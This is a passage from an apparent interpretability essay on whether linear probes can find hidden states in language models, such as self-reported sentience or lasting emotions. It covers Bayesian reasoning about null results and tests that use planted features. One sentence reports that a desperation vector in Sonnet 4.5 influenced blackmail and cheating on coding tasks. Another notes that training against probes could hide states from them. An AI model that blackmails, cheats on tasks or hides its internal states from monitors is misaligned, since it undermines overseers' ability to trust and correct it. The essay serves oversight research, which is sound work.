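A different approach is to ask models whether they are sentient and check whether their activations contradict the answer. Kaiser and Enderby did this in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (first released in January 2026), using models from three families with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans and language models in general.

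They trained three kinds of classifier to detect whether the true answer to a question is yes, using questions with known answers. Such a classifier might only predict what the model is about to say. To separate the true answer from the model's answer, they also told the models to answer every question with "yes" or every question with "no", and they included questions about dangerous knowledge that models tend to deny having.

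The table gives the average probability of "yes" for the 51 general questions about sentience, from the model's output and from the most reliable classifier, a logistic regression.

| Model | Humans: output | Humans: classifier | Itself: output | Itself: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

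The models attributed sentience to humans and denied their own, and the classifier's outputs matched these answers. The classifier could also detect some false denials. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about hacking or fraud, which were not in the classifier's training data, the classifier gave a probability of "yes" close to 1. When Kaiser and Enderby forced the model to answer "yes" to every question, the classifier still gave a probability below 0.25 that the model believed it was sentient. The outputs of the other two classifiers mostly matched the forced answers, so the researchers gave those classifiers less weight.

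All three classifiers are linear. One first projects the activations onto two directions, but its final score is still a weighted sum. Each classifier uses activations from a single layer at the final token of the question. Kaiser and Enderby explicitly state the underlying assumption that concepts like truth have simple and potentially linear representations.

This implies that the classifiers would miss a belief about sentience stored in a different form from the answers to factual questions, although the researchers did not test this. The classifiers could miss a belief encoded along a sharply bending curve or in a way that depends on scale. They could also miss a linearly encoded belief if its direction differed from the one for ordinary truth, or if it formed at another token. A nonlinear classifier trained on the same factual questions might not help, because its training would not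 teach it the unusual encoding.

The study is therefore good evidence that the models don't evaluate their denials the way they evaluate the falsehoods its classifiers could detect, but much weaker evidence about beliefs represented in other forms. None of the classifiers tests for sentience itself, and as Kaiser and Enderby point out, a model could say what it believes and still be wrong about itself.

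### What a nonlinear self-representation could look like

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have shown that a language model represents its own state nonlinearly. The closest result concerns personas that researchers assign to models. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three models about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged the activations for each persona over 40 questions. They report that these averages lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions.

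They tested this by using distances between personas to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. Predictions from straight-line distance were correct 61 to 62% of the time, and predictions from distance along the estimated surface 66 to 68%. Part of the gain came from rescaling some directions, which a linear method can also do. The curvature is also hard to establish from 2,000 points, since even a grid with two positions along each of 20 dimensions would have over a million points. A model that plays a paediatrician may also represent the character without representing anything about itself.

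Confidence is a more promising place to look for a curved representation, because it is a continuous quantity that the model computes about its own answer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models' estimates about numerical data lie on curved surfaces, though it studied no other kind of data. The linear probes of Kumaran and colleagues left about a quarter of the variance in stated confidence unexplained. Some of this could come from curvature in the representation, but it could equally be noise. Training a nonlinear probe at the same token, then steering along any curve it found, could help distinguish the two.

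A self-representation could also look nonlinear for the same reason the Othello board did. The emotion directions in Sonnet 4.5 distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, not the assistant from the user. Suppose either the user or the assistant is sad, but not both. A model could store whether the sad one is speaking and, separately, whether the assistant is speaking. The assistant is sad when both are true or both are false, which is the same exclusive-or pattern as the colour of an Othello disc. A linear probe for "the speaker is sad" would therefore succeed, but one for "the assistant is sad" would fail. Researchers could test this hypothesis by relabelling existing dialogues.

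## How much a failed linear search should count

Linear searches found no lasting emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no hidden belief in sentience in the models that Kaiser and Enderby tested. A null result should lower the probability that the state exists. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the search was to find the state if it was there, which depends partly on how often networks represent such things as directions.

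### Reasons to expect directions

One argument starts from how language models learn. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat text as the product of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a ruler is male or female. Let f₁ be the model's final activation for a context about a woman, f₀ the one for a context about a man, and Δ the output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king". Training should make "queen" likelier after f₁ and "king" likelier after f₀. In simplified form, it minimises

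exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

Many values of Δ make this loss small. But "actress" minus "actor" has the same loss, with the same f₁ and f₀, and Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent turns both differences towards one direction if the activations stay fixed. Gender then has a single direction among the output vectors, although the task didn't require one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, if two models give the same probabilities to every continuation, such a linear property holds in both or in neither, so it doesn't depend on which training run produced those probabilities.

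A different argument starts from the fact that a network is trained on only a few of the possible combinations of concepts but has to handle the rest. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what this requires. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, but a permitted training set could contain just 11: one starting combination and ten that each change a single concept. The paper requires linear classifiers trained on any permitted set to classify all 1,024 combinations correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever set they were trained on.

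Uselis and colleagues prove that an embedding can meet these demands only if it is a sum with one term per concept and the shifts caused by changing different concepts are at right angles to each other. Otherwise the shift from "cat" to "dog" might differ between indoor and outdoor scenes, and a classifier trained on indoor scenes could fail on outdoor ones. They found that embeddings from three families of image models partly had this structure, and that models with more of it did better on new combinations of concepts.

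This seems the best reason to expect a direction for a state that matters in many situations. Desperation in Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this, since a single vector affected both blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. The argument gives less reason to expect a direction for a state the model uses in only one narrow setting.

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* adds circumstantial evidence: people can merge two image generators by averaging their weights, and can often remove a concept from a model by erasing a linear subspace. A commenter on the post argues that linear codes also cope better with interference. Suppose other concepts disturb a stored value by 0.1. A linear readout is then off by 0.1 whatever the value was, but a readout that squares the value is off by 0.61 if the value was 3. However, Garg and colleagues showed that when many features are active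 at once, nonlinear decoders can recover them from fewer dimensions than linear decoders can.

The linear representation hypothesis also passed a risky test when Nanda found that a model trained on Othello represents the board linearly, as the hypothesis had predicted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* called this perhaps the strongest evidence so far, but added that the hypothesis "isn't known to be true".

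### Reasons for doubt

Both proofs assume that the last step is linear. Jiang and colleagues study a model that scores each word by a dot product. Uselis and colleagues study only linear classifiers, to exclude readouts that merely memorise. If a network has nonlinear layers before its final classifier, the theorem of Uselis and colleagues applies to the activations after those layers. So neither proof shows that a concept must have a direction in the middle of a language model, where most searches are done.

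Researchers sometimes justify tools such as steering vectors by pointing to the transformer's design, in which the residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs. John Hewitt replies in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is linear only in those outputs, which depend nonlinearly on everything before them.

A residual stream with a single number h shows the problem. Suppose the next layer adds 3h if h is positive and nothing otherwise. Steering h from −2 to −1 raises the result by 1, but steering it from 1 to 2 raises the result by 4, from 4 to 8. The effect of adding the same amount depends on where h started, even though the layer only adds to the stream. Hewitt points out that a network without a residual stream is a "sum" in the same empty sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer's output and zero on all the others.

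Hewitt also considers the reply that each layer at least reads the stream through weighted sums. It does begin that way, but it then applies a nonlinear function to thousands of such sums, and the combination can compute complicated functions. Reading the size of a number p regardless of its sign, for example, takes two neurons:

|p| = max(0, p) + max(0, −p).

A network can therefore read a simple magnitude code in one layer by using two neurons instead of one. This weakens the claim by Elhage and colleagues that nonlinear codes are inefficient, at least for simple codes.

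None of this is evidence that concepts are nonlinear. Hewitt sets that question aside, accepts that a model's output scores are linear in its last activation, and finds it fascinating that adding vectors works as often as it does. Residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to such additions. Hewitt concludes that trust in a linear method has to come from its results, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that the method will work.

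However, the results have a selection problem because most searches use linear tools. The post that argues for near-linearity lists this as a way its argument could fail. Its author guesses that networks are about 90% linear but calls the guess completely uncalibrated.

Linearity also seems to vary with the concept. Lee and colleagues report that a study of two language models found that relations such as country to capital tended to be linear only if the paired words often occurred together in the training data. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, and found it less reliable when examples of the same behaviour shifted activations in different directions. Braun's explanation is that a single line approximates such behaviours badly. Either a curved representation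 or a dataset that mixes several linear concepts under one label would have that effect.

Linear probes can still detect some representations that depart from linearity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* suggests that a direction can encode a value, such as a coordinate or a sine, instead of how strongly a concept is present. This breaks the rule that a longer vector means more of the same feature, but a linear probe can still read the value. When deciding how much a failed search should count, only the representations that the method would miss matter.

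It seems reasonable to expect most concepts that a model uses across many contexts to have directions, but nobody has measured what share do.

### From a null result to a probability

The inputs in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose the prior probability that a state exists is 30%. If it doesn't exist, the search still reports it 10% of the time. If it does, the search finds it 90% of the time when the code is linear, 40% when it is curved and 5% when the model stores the state by magnitude.

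Out of 1,000 such searches, 300 involve a state that exists and 700 don't. Of the 700, the search correctly reports nothing in 630. Someone who assumes that every state is linear expects it to miss 10% of the 300, or 30 states. After a null result, the probability that the state exists is then

30 / (30 + 630) = 4.5%.

Now suppose that 70% of such states are linear, 20% are curved and 10% use magnitude. The average detection rate is

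0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.715,

so the search misses 28.5% of the 300 states, or 85.5, and the probability after a null result is 85.5 / (85.5 + 630) = 12%. The table adds a case in which nonlinear codes are more common.

| Linear, curved, magnitude | Detection rate | States missed | Correct nulls | Probability after a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 90% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
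| 70%, 20%, 10% | 71.5% | 85.5 | 630 | 12% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 41% | 177 | 630 | 22% |

Someone who assumes linearity does the arithmetic correctly but assigns the search a 90% chance of success when its real average is 71.5% or 41%. The shape of the representation affects the calculation only through that average, so anything else that lowers the average has the same effect. A search that looks at the wrong tokens, as may have happened with Sonnet 4.5, could be only 41% sensitive even if every state were represented linearly, and a null result would again leave the probability at 22%.

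In all three rows the probability ends below the original 30%, so a failed search is still evidence of absence, but it is much better evidence about some codes than others. With the 70–20–10 shares, the probability that a linear state exists falls from 21% to 3%, while the probability of a curved one falls only from 6% to 5%. The probability of a magnitude-coded state rises slightly, from 3% to 4%, because in this example the search detects such states less often than it raises false alarms.

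Repeating the search helps less than squaring the average miss rate would suggest, because a state that the first search missed is more likely to have a code that the second will miss too. Even if the searches err independently within each type of code, the probability that both miss a state that is present is 8%, compared with about 4% from squaring the average. The second search would be more useful if it could detect curves or magnitude codes.

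### Emotions and self-representation

The 70–20–10 shares might be roughly right for the concepts that researchers usually study and wrong for a model's own states. With Othello, researchers could infer from the network's nearly perfect play that it was probably tracking the board, so they had a reason to keep looking after a poor probe score. The same was true of recurrent networks that repeated whole sequences. No comparable behaviour guarantees that a language model has a lasting sadness or a representation of itself. If a linear search misses such a state, researchers have no similar reason to try again, and the miss never enters the list of known nonlinear codes.

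Researchers also don't agree on what the labels should be. They can check that a text mentions Tuesday, but they can't check that a model is in hidden distress, so they have to use a stand-in, such as the emotion a story assigns to a character.

Neither problem makes a nonlinear code more likely, because training shapes the network's code regardless of which labels researchers have. But bad labels can make a search miss a linear state. If the 70–20–10 shares stay the same and bad labels cut the detection rate for linear states from 90% to 60%, the probability that the state is present despite a null result rises from 12% to 19%. For affect and self-representation, bad labels may be a bigger source of error than the shape of the code.

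Evidence about the code itself would have to come from elsewhere, and some of it favours linearity. Linear methods recover valence well, along with much of a model's confidence in its own answers. The generalisation argument also applies to any state that influences many kinds of behaviour. But if linearity depends on how often things occur together in training text, as it seems to for relations, a model's own states might be less likely to be linear because little text describes them. However, applying a finding about countries and capitals to a model's own states is a large extrapolation.

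A stronger reason to raise the nonlinear share would be training that penalises a model whenever a linear probe detects some state. The post on near-linearity warns that this pressure could push the state into a form the probe can't read. The probe's failure to detect the state would then be very weak evidence that the state is absent.

### Planting features to measure sensitivity

Researchers can measure the detection rates by training networks to represent known features in chosen ways, giving the networks to someone who doesn't know what is in them, and counting how many features a method recovers. Some networks should represent a feature on a circle, some should store one by magnitude, and some should represent one as an exclusive-or of two directions, like the colour of an Othello disc. The test should also include ordinary linear features, to check that the search works at all, and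 networks with no planted features, to measure false alarms.

Researchers need to check each planted feature before the test. A decoder built for the intended code should read the feature, and changing the feature should change the network's output. Otherwise, a method could fail simply because the feature isn't there. The researchers must also check that the network hasn't kept a second, linear copy. Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar test when they hid 48 shapes in artificial activations, but no network had learned or used those shapes.

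BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* is a small public example. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained a network to detect eight properties of short texts, such as whether a text mentions food or is a question. After one layer, the network represents all but one of these properties as directions. Entrants had to find the exception, explain its geometry and train a network with an even stranger encoding.

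The answer to the puzzle is "country". In one of the published solutions, *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, a linear probe for it scored 0.99 after the first layer, 0.43 after the second and 0.96 after the third, where guessing would give about 0.5. A nonlinear probe scored 0.96 after the second layer, so the information was still there. Texts that mention a country lie in the middle of an axis, and the other texts lie on one side or the other depending on whether they mention food. When the entrants reversed the sign of this coordinate depending on whether the text mentioned food, a linear probe's score rose from 0.43 to 0.93. Changing the coordinate also flipped the network's answers, which shows that the network uses it.

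The entrants describe the code as an exclusive-or with food. It could equally be called a magnitude code, since distance from the middle gives the answer. Because two people may give the same geometry different names, a planted-feature test should define each code by how its designers built it.

The linear probe found all seven linear features and missed the one nonlinear feature. Its overall detection rate of seven in eight, or 88%, doesn't generalize to other networks, because BlueDot chose the mix of features. The single miss is weak evidence about nonlinear features, since a method that detects 95% of them would still miss one in twenty. If the probe missed 20 similar features out of 20, we could say with 95% confidence that its detection rate for them was below 14%.

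Which layers the search covers also matters here. A probe applied only to the second layer would have missed "country", while one applied to all three would have found it twice. This is encouraging for linear searches that cover many layers, because they miss a feature only if it is nonlinear in every layer they cover, and networks often convert information to a linear form before they output it. A state that a model never reports directly might not be converted.

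BlueDot lists more than 150 correct submissions, but its entrants had labels for all eight features, knew which layer to examine and knew that exactly one feature would fail the linear test. Someone looking for an unknown emotional state has none of this information. A test closer to that search would withhold some labels and not reveal how many features the network contains, if any.

The puzzle's last task shows why a search for nonlinear features should also check for linear copies of them. The entrants tried to hide "sentiment" on a ring, with positive texts on a circle and negative ones at its centre. They first put the ring in two reserved dimensions of the change between the second and third layers. A linear probe on those two dimensions did no better than chance, but a linear probe could still read sentiment from the full change. When they put the ring in the second layer, distance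 from the centre predicted sentiment with 0.98 accuracy, but a linear probe on the full layer still scored 0.93. A researcher who checked only the ring would have counted sentiment as hidden, although a linear search of the layer would find it.

The entrants' explanation is that a layer encodes a feature redundantly when the feature has to share space with others. If larger networks do the same, a model with a nonlinear code for a state may often have a linear trace of it too, and the calculation's 5% detection rate would be too low. The 40% rate for curved codes could also be too low. Anthropic describes a vision model that represents the orientation of curves with about ten neurons, each covering a range of angles, although two neurons, one for the sine and one for the cosine, would have been enough. A linear probe can detect any of those ranges.

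Planted codes may be tidier than natural ones, in which case a method's score on them would overstate its sensitivity to natural ones. They also can't show how common linear and nonlinear codes are in real models, because researchers choose which codes to plant. To estimate that, researchers could list variables that a model must track to do its tasks, before probing for any of them, and then report how many turn out to be linear. Choosing the variables by behaviour would avoid counting only the concepts that linear tools had already found.

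### What to report with a null result

Untrained networks are a useful control mainly for positive results. If a search also finds the state in networks with random weights, its false-alarm rate is high. With the 70–20–10 shares, raising that rate from 10% to 30% cuts the probability that a reported state exists from 75% to 51%. The probability that the state exists after a null result rises only from 12% to 15%. A search that never finds anything would pass this control, so the control can't replace a measurement of sensitivity.

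Using an untrained network as a control helps researchers decide what counts as a null result. A researcher who compared Othello-GPT's linear probes for black and white only with guessing might have reported a weak representation of colour.

Researchers who report a null result should also list the codes their search could have detected. They should name the model, layer, feature and data, as Lee and colleagues ask of any claim of linearity, and state which tokens the search covered and how it scored on planted features. For example, they might report that a linear probe on the speaker's words at layer 20 found no lasting sadness, and that the same procedure recovered 18 of 20 planted directions, 7 of 20 circles and none of 20 magnitude codes.

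Readers could put those rates into the calculation with their own prior and shares. They would also know what to try next, in this case a probe for magnitude codes. Listing "any shape" isn't an option, because a search with no limits on its maps can find every algorithm in every network.
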